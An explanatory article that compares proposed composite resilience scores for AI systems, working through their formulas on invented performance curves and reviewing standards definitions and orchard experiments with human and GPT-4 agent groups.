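# Composite resilience scores for AI systems: whether resistance, recovery and adaptation can be combined, and what the result would measure

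## What do resistance, recovery and adaptation mean for an AI system?

The resilience of an AI system is, roughly, how well it keeps working when its conditions get worse. Definitions often include three abilities: keeping performance while something is wrong (resistance), regaining performance afterwards (recovery), and changing in a way that affects later performance (adaptation). A composite resilience score would measure these separately and combine them into one number, as the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has proposed with a benchmark built on three similar pillars. A buyer or regulator could then rank two systems without reading pages of test results. A profile would instead report the separate scores side by side, without a total.

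Buyers usually get a system's accuracy in a one-off test instead of a measure of its resilience. In *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence*, Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues (2021) point out that accuracy and similar metrics cover only the test data. They don't measure how a model performs on a wider range of data, under attack, or a year later, when the conditions that produced the data have changed. Two models that both score 90 per cent may perform differently once a camera lens gets dirty. In their review *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence*, Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2023) describe design methods that choose a system's settings by maximising a weighted sum of normal performance and a resilience index. The weights would be unnecessary if good normal performance always brought resilience with it.

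### The performance curve

A disturbance is a change or fault that can lower a system's performance. It may be an attack, a tool that stops responding, or a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to build the system and the data it receives in use. The baseline is the performance of the same system without the disturbance. The performance curve plots performance over time before, during and after the disturbance.

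The baseline is better taken as how the system would have performed without the disruption than as its level just before the disruption began. In *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024) studied groups of AI agents in a simulated orchard where apples regrow only if the agents leave some on the trees. They measured the group's welfare with and without a disruption, such as the arrival of agents that over-harvest. The undisturbed measurements form a reference curve, which need not be ideal or flat. A greedy group can strip the orchard with no outside disruption, so if its welfare were compared with that of its own first day, a decline that would have happened anyway would be attributed to the disruption.

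Three invented systems each perform at 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 until a disturbance occurs. This flat baseline makes the arithmetic simple enough to do by hand.

- System A falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and stays there.
- System B falls from 0.90 to 0.50 and climbs in a straight line back to 0.90 over 10 time units.
- System C falls from 0.90 to 0.70. Its operators retrain it on the new conditions, and over 10 time units it climbs to 0.95 and stays there.

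Resistance is how much performance a system keeps while a disturbance acts on it. Most machine-learning papers call it robustness. On these curves, a smaller drop means more resistance, so A, which loses 0.10, resists best and B worst. Recovery is the return of lost performance towards the baseline, and it varies in extent, speed and the effort required. B recovers fully, at 0.04 per time unit, while A does not recover at all. The curves don't show whether B's recovery took an automatic restart or a weekend of work by the whole engineering team.

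Adaptation is a lasting change in the deployed system that alters how it performs later (some proposals call it plasticity). It is harder to identify than resistance or recovery because the curve records performance, not changes to the system. C ends above its old level because it changed, but B's curve would look the same whether its operators repaired a weakness or the failed tool came back online with no change to B. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to look inside the system or disturb it a second time and see whether the drop is smaller.

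Adaptation does not have to improve performance. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues, who speak of a system's ability to "transform", allow the resulting change in performance to be positive, neutral or negative. Moskalenko and colleagues give a reason to expect some negative changes: it is hard to adapt a large AI system quickly without catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old.

A's flat line at 0.80 measures its resistance if the disturbance is still acting, since A has not yet had a chance to recover. If the disturbance ended long ago, the same line shows that A has failed to recover. So a tester needs to record the disturbance as well as the performance, even to measure resistance and recovery, the two parts that seem easiest to see.

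### Where the words come from

Much of this vocabulary is older than the AI literature, and "resilience" already had two nearly opposite meanings when it entered that literature. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, the ecologist Holling (1973) defined stability as the ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. A system was more stable if it returned faster and more smoothly. He defined resilience as the ability to absorb change and still persist, with the same relationships among the populations that make up the system.

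His central example was the spruce-fir forest of eastern Canada, where an insect called the spruce budworm is very rare for long stretches. When a run of dry years coincides with mature stands of fir, its numbers explode and it destroys much of the mature balsam fir. There had been six such outbreaks since the early 1700s. Between outbreaks, the fir crowds the spruce and birch. An outbreak gives them room again, while young fir grows up to replace the dead trees. The populations swing wildly, and these swings keep every species in the forest, so Holling called the community highly unstable and enormously resilient. He contrasted it with the commercial fisheries of the Great Lakes, where the waters were uniform and sheltered from extremes of climate, and fish stocks fluctuated little. Several stocks crashed after a period of intense fishing and showed no sign of returning once the fishing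 eased.

Many later authors used "resilience" for exactly the property that Holling had called stability, the return to normal, and in 1996 Holling himself gave that usage the name "engineering resilience". Its best-known picture comes from work on earthquakes. Bruneau and colleagues (2003), in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*, plotted the quality of a community's infrastructure as a percentage, Q(t), which drops when the earthquake strikes at time t₀ and reaches 100 again when repairs finish at t₁. The loss of resilience is the area between the curve and the 100 per cent line:

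loss = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁

If performance drops suddenly and climbs back steadily, as B's does, this area is a triangle. Measured from B's own baseline of 0.90, the triangle is 0.40 deep and 10 time units long, so the loss is ½ × 0.40 × 10 = 2.0. This loss is already a small composite, because it combines the depth of the drop with the length of the return. A never returns to its baseline, so it has no t₁ and no triangle. Its loss grows by 0.10 every time unit, so the total depends on the observation window, the period over which the tester counts performance.

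Holling thought that the choice between the two views should depend on the kind of system. Constancy is the natural concern for a device engineered to do specific tasks in a narrow range of predictable conditions, while persistence matters more for a system that keeps meeting unexpected ones. AI systems share features of both. They have performance targets, as the device does, but people want resilience ratings for them because their conditions of use are broad and unpredictable.

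The ecological property would also take more work to measure. Holling described systems as having domains of attraction, which are regions of possible states where a system keeps its regular behaviour. If something pushes the system across the boundary of its domain, its behaviour changes abruptly, as it did with the fish. Resilience in this sense concerns the distance to that boundary. A, B and C each met only one disturbance, and their curves do not show how much larger it could have been before the system failed for good. Finding that out would take a series of increasingly severe disturbances.

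*Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering* (Woods, 2015) sorts the many meanings of resilience into four groups: rebound from trauma to equilibrium, robustness, graceful extensibility, and network architectures that can sustain the ability to adapt to future surprises. Rebound is another name for recovery, and robustness is another name for resistance. Sustained adaptability is close to adaptation, but it also requires that the capacity to adapt lasts, which no single disturbance can test.

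Graceful extensibility has no obvious counterpart on the curve. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) describes brittleness as a rapid collapse in performance when events push a system past its limits. A gracefully extensible system keeps working beyond those limits by drawing on new resources and ways of working, as an emergency room does after a mass-casualty event. Woods would measure the risk of saturation, meaning how much room for manoeuvre the system has left compared with what present and coming events will demand.

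Two systems with identical curves can differ greatly in how well they would withstand another disturbance. Suppose A stays at 0.80 by passing hard cases to human reviewers. A can probably withstand another disturbance if the reviewers have hours to spare, but its performance may collapse if they are already working nights.

The example also depends on the system boundary, which determines whether the system under test is only the model, includes the product around it, or also includes the people who run it. The reviewers' spare hours count toward A's resilience only if the reviewers are part of A. The boundary matters for Woods's concept because he drew it from studies of how people in various roles adapt to surprises, and a test that excludes those people would miss what they contribute.

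### What AI authors and standards bodies mean by resilience

In their review, Moskalenko and colleagues found that AI authors mean very different things by "resilience". In one paper they cite, it means robustness to adversarial attacks, which are inputs altered to mislead the model. In another, it means robustness to injected faults. Two more papers measure how much disturbance a system absorbs but not how fast it recovers. Another, which compares learning algorithms for data that drifts over time, measures only recovery rates. They add that very few studies consider more than one resilience property at once.

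Researchers who want the whole concept of resilience also define it differently. Moskalenko and colleagues take four stages (preparation, absorption, recovery and adaptation) from a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences report on natural disasters. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues use five verbs (anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from and transform) and apply their definition to a group of agents, human or machine, whose joint welfare is under threat. Eigner and colleagues first suggest that no AI system can count as resilient if its use is "fraught with fundamental mistrust". They then set that wider idea aside for a technical definition, which combines several from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and also begins with anticipating and preparing.

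Preparation fits poorly in a score based on the performance curve. It happens before the disturbance, while the curve is still flat, and shows up only as a smaller drop or a quicker return. A composite that scored preparation and resistance separately would risk counting the same thing twice.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary framework for managing AI risk, uses two meanings of resilience in one short section. It first calls a system resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, or if it can maintain its functions and degrade gracefully when necessary. One paragraph later, it defines resilience as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". Under the first definition, A is arguably resilient, because it lost only a ninth of its performance and kept working. Under the second, B is resilient and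 A is not, even though B lost almost half its performance.

NIST defines robustness separately, as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance in varied circumstances, and places it under validity and reliability. This definition is hard to distinguish from the first sense of resilience. NIST is now revising the framework.

ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (2024), a draft standard for engineered systems, defines resilience in terms of what the user needs, as the "ability to provide required capability when faced with adversity". According to a note, the capability required under adversity may differ from the one required in normal operation. How A and B compare under this definition therefore depends on the threshold for required capability. If the job needs 0.75 under adversity, A never falls below the threshold and B is below it for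 6.25 time units. If the job needs 0.85, B is below the threshold for 8.75 time units, while A drops below it and never recovers.

The draft of ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (2026) sets out three fundamental objectives: avoiding adversity, withstanding it and recovering from it. The final text, published in June 2026, keeps all three in its introduction. According to ISO/IEC, work on resilience traditionally focused on recovery, then widened to include withstanding adversity, and only recently came to include avoiding it.

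NIST's two descriptions leave out avoidance, which a performance curve cannot show because a system that never meets the disturbance has a flat line. NIST treats robustness as related to resilience, while the ISO/IEC draft treats it as one of the means to resilience. The draft covers adaptation in a note to the definition and through means such as agility and evolution, but not as a separate objective. It also allows recovery to exceed the loss, so C's entire rise from 0.70 to 0.95 could count as recovery, whereas a scheme with a separate adaptation score would credit at least part of the rise to adaptation.

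Suppose one tester rates resilience as the share of baseline performance that a system keeps at its lowest point, and another rates it as the share of the loss that the system regains. A scores 0.89 with the first tester and 0 with the second, while B scores 0.56 and 1. Both testers can cite the same page of NIST to support their definitions. The two ratings share no component and rank the systems in opposite orders, but the buyer, or an official applying the EU AI Act, which also uses the term, would see both reported as "resilience".

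## Which single scores have been proposed?

A single resilience score would allow AI systems to be ranked, and researchers have proposed several. One adds up points for each part of resilience, another compares areas under the performance curve, and a third extends the area comparison to several disturbances in a row. The two area-based scores come with instructions for calculating them from test results, but the points score does not.

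### Points for three pillars

*AI Resilience* (Spleiss, 2024), a white paper that the Cloud Security Alliance published in May of that year, proposes the score that looks most like a product label. Most of the paper covers AI governance, past failures of AI systems and the rules in different industries, and the score takes up one paragraph near the end. The score is based on a definition from psychology, in which resilience is the ability to resist stressors, recover from them and grow from them. Spleiss turns these abilities into three pillars.

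- Resistance is the ability to maintain a required minimum performance in the face of intrusion, manipulation, misuse and abuse.
- Resilience concerns the time, capacity and capability that a system needs to get back to the required minimum after an incident. This pillar has the same name as the whole and corresponds to recovery.
- Plasticity refers to permanent change. It can be harmful, like a fractured bone, or useful, like the effect of training.

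The paper suggests a score "from 0 to 10" and gives the example 16:5-8-3, where 16 is the sum of the three pillar scores that follow it. Since 16 is above 10, the range most likely applies to each pillar, with the total running from 0 to 30. That fits every number in the example. Spleiss may instead have meant the overall score to run from 0 to 10, in which case it should perhaps have been the average, 5.3, but the paper explicitly calls the first number a sum.

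On the most likely reading, a system with 8-8-0 also totals 16. It could be a model that has strong defences and a good backup but never changes after deployment. The 5-8-3 system is easier to disrupt but adapts somewhat after incidents. If assessors award whole points, 90 different profiles add up to 16. Each point gained on one pillar fully compensates for a point lost on another.

Spleiss prints the pillars next to the total, so a buyer could still tell these systems apart. She thinks that a variety of AI systems with different approaches to resilience makes the world safer, and that the distribution of points across the pillars could help people who combine several systems judge the risks. Someone pairing two systems would want them to have different weak spots, which two totals of 16 would not show.

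A larger gap is that the paper gives no test for awarding points. It doesn't specify which disturbances to apply, how to set the required minimum, how fast a recovery has to be, or what separates a 5 from an 8. Spleiss calls standardised metrics essential but leaves others to develop them. Until those metrics exist, two assessors could give the same system 16 and 22 without either breaking a rule. The choice of required minimum alone could change A's points a lot, just as the threshold for required capability changed A's standing under the ISO/IEC definition.

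Plasticity would be the hardest pillar to score. Permanent change can be good or bad, so the scale needs a rule for what 0 means. If 0 means no change, the scale has no score for a system that learned the wrong lesson from an attack. If 0 means the worst possible change, a model that never changes should score somewhere in the middle, and 8-8-0 would describe a system that its incidents had permanently damaged.

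A blog post by Spleiss (2024), in *AI Resilience & Diversity*, followed in June, renaming resistance as robustness and changing the definitions. Robustness now means withstanding threats without compromising performance, so A, which lost 0.10, falls short whatever the minimum is. Recovery means returning to the earlier state without changing how the AI functions, and plasticity means matching or exceeding earlier performance through such changes. This separates recovery from adaptation more clearly, so C's climb after retraining would presumably earn points only for plasticity. The post adds no scoring rule.

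### The area under the performance curve

Moskalenko and colleagues had already described a score that needs no assessor's judgement once the curve exists. Their review calls it the integral resilience indicator:

R = (1 ÷ |E|) × Σ [ ∫ C(t) dt ÷ ∫ C_nominal(t) dt ]

C(t) is the system's performance at time t, and C_nominal(t) is its performance in the normal state. Both integrals run from 0 to T_c, the end of the observation window, which the review calls the control period. E is the set of disturbances, and |E| is how many there are. So the score is the area under the actual curve as a share of the area under the normal one, averaged over the disturbances. Bruneau's triangle instead measured the area lost to an earthquake.

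After a single disturbance at time 0, A performs at 0.80 instead of 0.90 throughout, so its R is 0.80 ÷ 0.90, or 0.889, over any window. B averages 0.70 over the first 10 time units as it recovers from 0.50, so its area is 7.0 against a normal 9.0, and its R is 0.778. Over 20 time units, B's area is 7.0 + 9.0 = 16.0 out of 18.0, which gives an R of 0.889. Over 40, it is 34.0 out of 36.0, or 0.944.

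| Observation window | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 time units | 0.889 | 0.778 | 0.917 |
| 20 time units | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.986 |
| 40 time units | 0.889 | 0.944 | 1.021 |

A scores higher than B in the short window, the same in the middle one and lower in the long one. All of B's loss of 2.0 occurs by time 10, so it becomes a smaller share of the window as the window gets longer. A's loss grows in proportion to the window, so its share stays the same.

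Moskalenko and colleagues would choose the window from a preliminary estimate of the average interval between disturbances. The reversal between A and B then makes sense, because the better system depends on how often disturbances occur. If they occur every 10 time units, B is always recovering, and A is the better choice. If the interval is 40, B is back to normal for three quarters of the time. The comparison assumes that A would still be at 0.80 when the next disturbance came and would lose nothing more, but A's single curve isn't enough to confirm this. The estimate also has to be good, because a tester who puts the interval at 15 when it is 30 will pick the wrong system.

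C's score can exceed 1, although the review says that dividing by normal performance maps the score onto a scale from 0 to 1. C ends up above its normal level, so it scores more than 1 in any window longer than 25 time units. At exactly 25 it scores 1.000, the same as a system whose performance never changed. A score of 1 can therefore mean either that the disturbance had no effect or that a later gain offset an early loss.

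In machine learning, according to the review, the horizontal axis counts the data that has passed through the system, or the number of mini-batches, instead of clock time. A mini-batch is the small set of examples that a model processes in one training step. A system that needs 1,000 mini-batches to recover therefore gets the same score whether they take an hour or a month. If B's engineers spent a weekend finding the fault before they began to retrain, an axis of training steps would leave out that weekend. The score also leaves out the resources used in the recovery. The review covers these under a separate indicator, resourcefulness, which divides the gain in resilience by the extra resources that went into it.

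In their review, Moskalenko and colleagues describe black-box tests that produce the curves using three kinds of disturbance. Testers flip random bits in the memory that holds the model's weights. They attack an image classifier by changing a few pixels a lot or all the pixels slightly. They simulate drift by swapping the labels of some classes and continuing to train the model. Disturbances of the same nominal size can do very different amounts of damage (a flipped bit matters more at the front of a number than at the end), so Moskalenko and colleagues recommend doing many runs and reporting the median and the spread.

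The review also sets a pass mark for drift, counting adaptation as successful if performance returns to at least 95 per cent of its earlier level. For the invented systems, the pass mark is 0.855. B reaches it just before time 9, but A never does. The pass mark isn't part of R, so A can fail it and still get the same score as B.

The score could also support a guarantee. The tester sets a minimum for R and the largest acceptable probability of falling below it, then runs enough random disturbances to accept or reject, at a chosen level of confidence, the claim that the system stays within that limit. For example, the tester might certify with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 5 per cent of bit-flip faults of a given intensity would push R below 0.8. Moskalenko and colleagues adapted this procedure from work on robustness and note that nobody had yet verified how fast a system recovers.

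R combines resistance and recovery into one area. A tie at 0.889 over 20 time units doesn't show that B spent part of the window at little more than half its normal performance. R has no separate term for lasting change. Such change can raise the area, as it does for C, but the formula can't distinguish it from an ordinary recovery. The average also doesn't depend on the order of the disturbances. A system that scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on three successive attacks gets 0.7, and so does one that scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, although the first seems to be learning and the second deteriorating.

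### Rewarding improvement between disturbances

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues designed their 2024 score so that the order matters. They call the property it measures cooperative resilience because they wanted to score groups of agents by their joint welfare. The calculation has four stages.

The first stage produces a disturbed curve and a reference curve for each measure of the group's welfare. The simulated orchard has four measures: apples per agent, trees per agent, how equally the agents share the apples, and how hungry they are.

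The second stage gives each disturbance a score on each measure, using a formula from earlier work on infrastructure and natural hazards:

J = (t_i + F × Δt_f + G × Δt_r) ÷ (t_i + Δt_f + Δt_r)

Here t_i is the time of the incident. F, the failure profile, is the area under the disturbed curve divided by the area under the reference curve, from the incident to the lowest point. G, the recovery profile, is the same ratio from the lowest point until the time by which the system should have settled. Δt_f and Δt_r are the lengths of these two periods. A group can get a score without fully recovering, and its score can exceed 1 if it does better than its reference.

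F and G each multiply the length of their own period, but nothing multiplies t_i, so the formula counts all the time before the incident as full performance. Suppose that both profiles are 0.5 and that failure and recovery together take 10 time units. An incident at time 10 gives a score of (10 + 5) ÷ 20 = 0.75, and an incident at time 90 gives (90 + 5) ÷ 100 = 0.95. The system responds the same way in both cases, but its second score is 0.20 higher because the tester waited longer.

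Without the waiting time and with a flat reference curve, J equals the area ratio, and B again scores 0.778 over its 10 time units. The area ratio has the same weakness whenever the disturbance arrives partway through the control period, because its integrals start at 0 and include the quiet time before the disturbance. Counting that time is defensible if the score is meant to describe a service life, since long stretches without incident are part of what the owner gets. In a test where the experimenter chooses when the incident happens, it's hard to see what the extra credit measures.

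The third stage combines the scores for successive disturbances. For the first two it is

[(J₁ + J₂) ÷ 2] × [1 + (J₂ − J₁)]

and the result then goes through the same step with the score for each later disturbance. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues cap the result at 1 and set negative values to 0. A group that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84. If the scores come in the other order, it gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Neither the pillar points nor the area ratio includes a calculation that rewards improvement of this kind.

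The reward is so large that, once J₁ is above 0.5, coping better with the first disturbance lowers the total. The group with 0.6 and 0.8 gets more than either of its scores, and more than a group that scored 0.8 both times, which gets 0.80. A group with 0.9 and 0.8 gets only 0.765. A small increase in J₁ changes the result by (1 − 2J₁) ÷ 2 times that increase, which is negative when J₁ is above 0.5.

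The waiting time can also make a group appear to improve. For example, two disturbances might occur at steps 50 and 250, both with profiles of 0.5 over 100 steps. If t_i counts from the start of the episode, they score 0.667 and 0.857, and the third stage turns these into 0.907, even though the group did no better the second time. The printed formula doesn't specify whether t_i restarts for each disturbance, which greatly affects the score.

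The last stage takes the harmonic mean of the four measures of welfare, which is the number of measures divided by the sum of their reciprocals. If three measures score 0.9 and the fourth 0.3, the ordinary average is 0.75 and the harmonic mean is 0.60. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues chose it so that poor performance on any one measure would pull the total down. This penalty applies to the welfare measures (apples, trees, equality and hunger), not to resistance, recovery and adaptation. Within the second stage, a mild failure can still make up for a slow recovery, as it can in the area ratio.

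### The orchard experiments

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tried the score on two kinds of agents. They trained one kind by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, here one point for each apple eaten. The other kind used the language model GPT-4, which planned each agent's moves from a written description of what that agent could see.

The disturbance in the first experiment was a sudden loss of apples, which happened one to three times per episode. Each apple disappeared with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, but at least one was left on every tree. Scores generally fell as the losses became more frequent or more severe, and the GPT-4 agents were affected more than the trained agents. The trained agents also scored higher overall, which Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute to the agents' training in episodes with varying numbers of apples.

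Some results didn't fit this pattern. When the losses were mildest, the trained agents scored higher with three disturbances than with two. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute this to the third stage, which rewards a group for tolerating later disturbances better. That may describe the arithmetic correctly, but they mention no further training during the test, so it isn't clear that the agents had learned anything between losses. The orchard might have been in a state where the third loss did less harm. With two disturbances, the trained agents also scored lower when the probability was 0.3 than when it was 0.5. The researchers suggest that the agents' dynamics and variability between scenarios contributed. Their example curves average only five episodes, so chance could be part of the explanation.

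The timing of the losses also makes the trend harder to interpret. A single loss always came at step 250 for the trained agents, while in scenarios with two or three losses the first came at step 50. The scenarios with more than one loss therefore also had a shorter undisturbed period at the start, and the formula gives that period the maximum score.

The second experiment introduced two bots that harvested without restraint and left after a short, medium or long stay. Both kinds of agents scored lower the longer the bots stayed, but this time the GPT-4 agents did better in all three scenarios. In the example curves, the trained agents kept harvesting at the same rate after the bots left, while the number of apples in the GPT-4 orchard began to return towards its reference. The ranking reversed because the disturbance was different, so a single score for either kind of agent would depend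 on how many disturbances of each type the tester included.

### People and language-model agents compared

In December 2025 the same research group added human players to the orchard. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents, and some groups of each kind could communicate. In those groups, people could send short voice messages and agents could write up to 50 words at a time. An over-harvesting bot was present throughout every episode, and the groups also faced the nine combinations of apple losses, in order from mildest to harshest. After each scenario, the agents answered 20 questions about what had happened and stored the lessons in a memory bank for later scenarios.

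The 2025 score still counts the time before the incident at full value in the numerator. This is harder to justify here because the bot was already at work. If that time runs until the first loss of apples, the formula counts a period of steady over-harvesting as undisturbed. The score also keeps the harmonic mean of four measures, with trees and apples now counted for the whole orchard. The printed formulas do not include the reward for improving between disturbances, although the definition of cooperative resilience still includes the ability to transform. Any learning from one scenario to the next would appear in the series of nine scores, but no term in the score measures it.

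The formulas printed in the 2025 paper also have a problem. They define F and G, which were ratios of areas in the 2024 paper, as integrals of a ratio over time, and then multiply them by time again. For an incident at time 10, followed by 5 time units of failure and 5 of recovery at half the baseline, they give 1.75, which would count as exceptional recovery by the paper's interpretation. The formulas probably omit a division by the length of each period, since the paper says that it adopts the earlier method. But anyone who programmed the score from the printed formulas would get very different numbers.

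Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues changed the baseline more deliberately. In 2024 each group was scored against its own undisturbed performance. In 2025 the groups behaved so differently even without disturbances that the researchers gave them all one baseline, the median of the four groups' typical values. This makes the scores easier to compare, but they no longer isolate the effect of the disturbance. A group that always looks after its trees will score well against the common baseline even if a disturbance reduces its performance as much as any other group's.

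With that caveat, the human groups scored higher than the GPT-4 groups throughout, and their scores stayed fairly stable as the losses grew worse. Talking helped them only a little. The GPT-4 groups' scores fell sharply in the harder scenarios when the agents couldn't communicate. When they could, their scores stayed high in several intermediate scenarios and fell mainly when losses were both frequent and severe. At the end of a typical episode, the human groups had apples left in the orchard, while the agents tended to have picked them all.

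Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues then ran a longer version with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth. They included only people because the GPT-4 groups had been exhausting the orchard before step 250. The human groups that could talk scored above 0.79 in all nine scenarios. They suggest that the gap may extend to other language-model agents that rely on planning, reflection and memory, but this is a guess, because they tested only GPT-4, which was already an old model by then.

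### Other scores from 2025 and 2026

A more compact single score appeared in June 2026. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shift adaptation score for agents whose environment changes:

SAS = √(Z_final × Z_end) ÷ [1 + (T_rec ÷ H_post) × (1 − Δ_rec) × (1 − Z_end)]

Z_final combines performance before and after the shift, and Z_end is performance at the end of the window. T_rec ÷ H_post is the recovery time as a share of the period after the shift. Δ_rec is the gain from the lowest point to the end. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the denominator is meant to penalise slow recovery.

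The penalty is small if performance ends high. Over a window of 20 time units, B takes half the window to recover, gains 0.40 and ends at 0.90, so the denominator is 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 1.03, which lowers its score by about 3 per cent. If B had fallen only to 0.80 and taken just as long to recover, its smaller gain would have raised the denominator to 1.045, so the shallower fall would have brought a heavier penalty. The numerator should offset this, because it also includes performance after the shift. Despite its name, the formula does not show whether the agent has changed or the environment has become easier again.

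*ControlledShifts* (August 2026) proposes a "unified robustness score" for models that predict the paths of moving objects. The score is a geometric mean of the results within each benchmark, averaged over the benchmarks. The models are trained on one set of conditions and scored on another, so the score covers resistance but not recovery or adaptation. Even so, each model gets two numbers, one for how well it maintains its own performance and one for how it compares with a simple predictor.

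The choice of a required minimum could change A's rating a lot. *Resilient LLM-Empowered Semantic MAC Protocols via Zero-Shot Adaptation and Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a paper on network protocols that use language models, proposes a "meta-resilience" that integrates resilience over a range of possible minimums, or targets, instead of fixing one. A simple version for the invented systems would take the share of the 20 time units that each system spends at or above its target, and average this over targets from 0.75 to 0.85. A always meets targets up to 0.80 and never meets higher ones, so it scores 0.50. B scores 0.625. The tester still has to choose the range, and A would score 1 if it ran from 0.70 to 0.80.

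Outside AI, the usual method is a weighted sum. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) gives a general form for communication networks that puts each resilience metric on a common scale, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1 and depend on the application. Apart from its scale, the Cloud Security Alliance total is a special case of this sum, with equal weights and whole points. The network text recommends such an index for ranking designs "under consistent weighting schemes", but two vendors with different customers might not use the same weights.

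Many recent authors measure several parts of resilience without combining them into a single score. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), which studies agents that manage power grid congestion, measures the area between the reward curves of a disturbed and an undisturbed agent. It also counts the episodes of decline and of restoration separately, and tracks how far the grid's state departs from what it would have been without the disturbance. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), a household-robot benchmark, likewise has separate metrics for rebound, stability and graceful extensibility.

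For language-model agents, *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (2025) reports three measures separately. A hybrid agent recovered from its own errors in 28.8 per cent of multi-step tasks, stayed logically consistent in 77.33 per cent of longer workflows, and improved by 0.27 on average after seeing a few examples. An agent built around external tools nearly matched it on self-recovery (27.47 per cent) but improved by only 0.17, the least of any agent in the comparison. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, lists the same three measures under resilience and adaptation. Its formula for self-recovery divides by all multi-step tasks, including those in which nothing went wrong, so an agent that never makes a mistake scores 0, and adding this figure to a composite score would penalise the most reliable agents.

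*RESMETRIC* (2025), a software tool for systems that adjust themselves while running, calculates a range of resilience metrics from the same data, including area under the curve, robustness and recovery rate. Its paper finds no consensus on which metric is best and argues that the choice should depend on the system, how its quality is measured and what its stakeholders care about.

The single scores for AI systems cover the three parts as follows.

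| Score | Resistance | Recovery | Adaptation | How the parts combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-pillar points, Spleiss | Yes, but no test | Yes, but no test | Yes, but no test | Sum, with the parts printed beside it |
| Area ratio, Moskalenko and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No separate term | One area, averaged over disturbances |
| Cooperative resilience of 2024, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only as improvement between disturbances | Average weighted by time, then a reward for improvement, then a harmonic mean over measures of welfare |
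| Cooperative resilience of 2025, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No separate term | Average weighted by time, then a harmonic mean over measures of welfare |
| Shift adaptation score, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* | Yes | Yes | No separate term | Geometric mean, divided by a penalty for slow recovery |
| Unified robustness score, *ControlledShifts* | Yes | No | No | Geometric mean within a benchmark, then an average over benchmarks |

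## How is resistance measured?

Resistance is the easiest of the three parts to test. In machine learning, the tester usually runs the same model on an ordinary test set and a disturbed one, and doesn't need to measure time. The difficult part is deciding how to compare the two results.

### Four ways to compare the same results

Suppose system X scores 0.95 normally and 0.76 under a disturbance, while system Y goes from 0.70 to 0.63. Four measures of resistance are in common use, and they don't all rate the same system as more resistant.

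| Measure | X | Y | Better system | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance under disturbance | 0.76 | 0.63 | X | Working well in bad conditions, for whatever reason |
| Drop from baseline | 0.19 | 0.07 | Y | Losing few points |
| Ratio to baseline | 0.80 | 0.90 | Y | Keeping a large share of normal performance |
| Effective robustness | −0.03 | +0.05 | Y | Doing better than other systems with the same baseline |

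Calculating effective robustness requires a reference group. The figures in the table assume that other systems with a baseline of 0.95 typically score 0.79 under this disturbance, and those with a baseline of 0.70 typically score 0.58. If the typical scores were 0.72 and 0.65 instead, X's effective robustness would be +0.04 and Y's would be −0.02, reversing their order without any change to either system.

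X performs better than Y both with and without the disturbance, so a buyer who expects only these two conditions has no reason to choose Y. To justify using the ratio, as researchers at Princeton do for AI agents, it has to predict something about untested conditions. For example, if every further disturbance of the same size left X with 80 per cent of its remaining performance and Y with 90 per cent, Y would overtake X at the third disturbance, by 0.51 to 0.49. Finding out whether real systems decline like that would take more than two measurements per system.

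The drop and the ratio can also rank systems differently. A system that falls from 0.40 to 0.28 has a smaller drop than X but keeps only 70 per cent of its baseline. Both measures favour systems whose baseline leaves little room to fall. A program that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a drop of 0 and a ratio of 1 under any disturbance. A developer could therefore improve a system's resistance score by deliberately lowering its baseline.

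The ratio also depends on whether the tester counts successes or failures. A system whose accuracy falls from 0.99 to 0.95 keeps 96 per cent of its accuracy, and one that falls from 0.60 to 0.54 keeps 90 per cent. But the first system now makes five times as many errors as before, while the second makes only 1.15 times as many.

### Corrupted photographs

Much of the early work on these measures used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made a disturbed version called ImageNet-C. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to the test photographs, including noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. For each corruption c they calculated a corruption error:

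CE_c = (E_1,c + … + E_5,c) ÷ (A_1,c + … + A_5,c)

E_s,c is the share of photographs with corruption c at severity s that the classifier gets wrong, and A_s,c is the same share for AlexNet, an older network used as a baseline. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption. Otherwise, harder corruptions such as fog would influence the average more than easier ones such as a change of brightness. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these ratios over all 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

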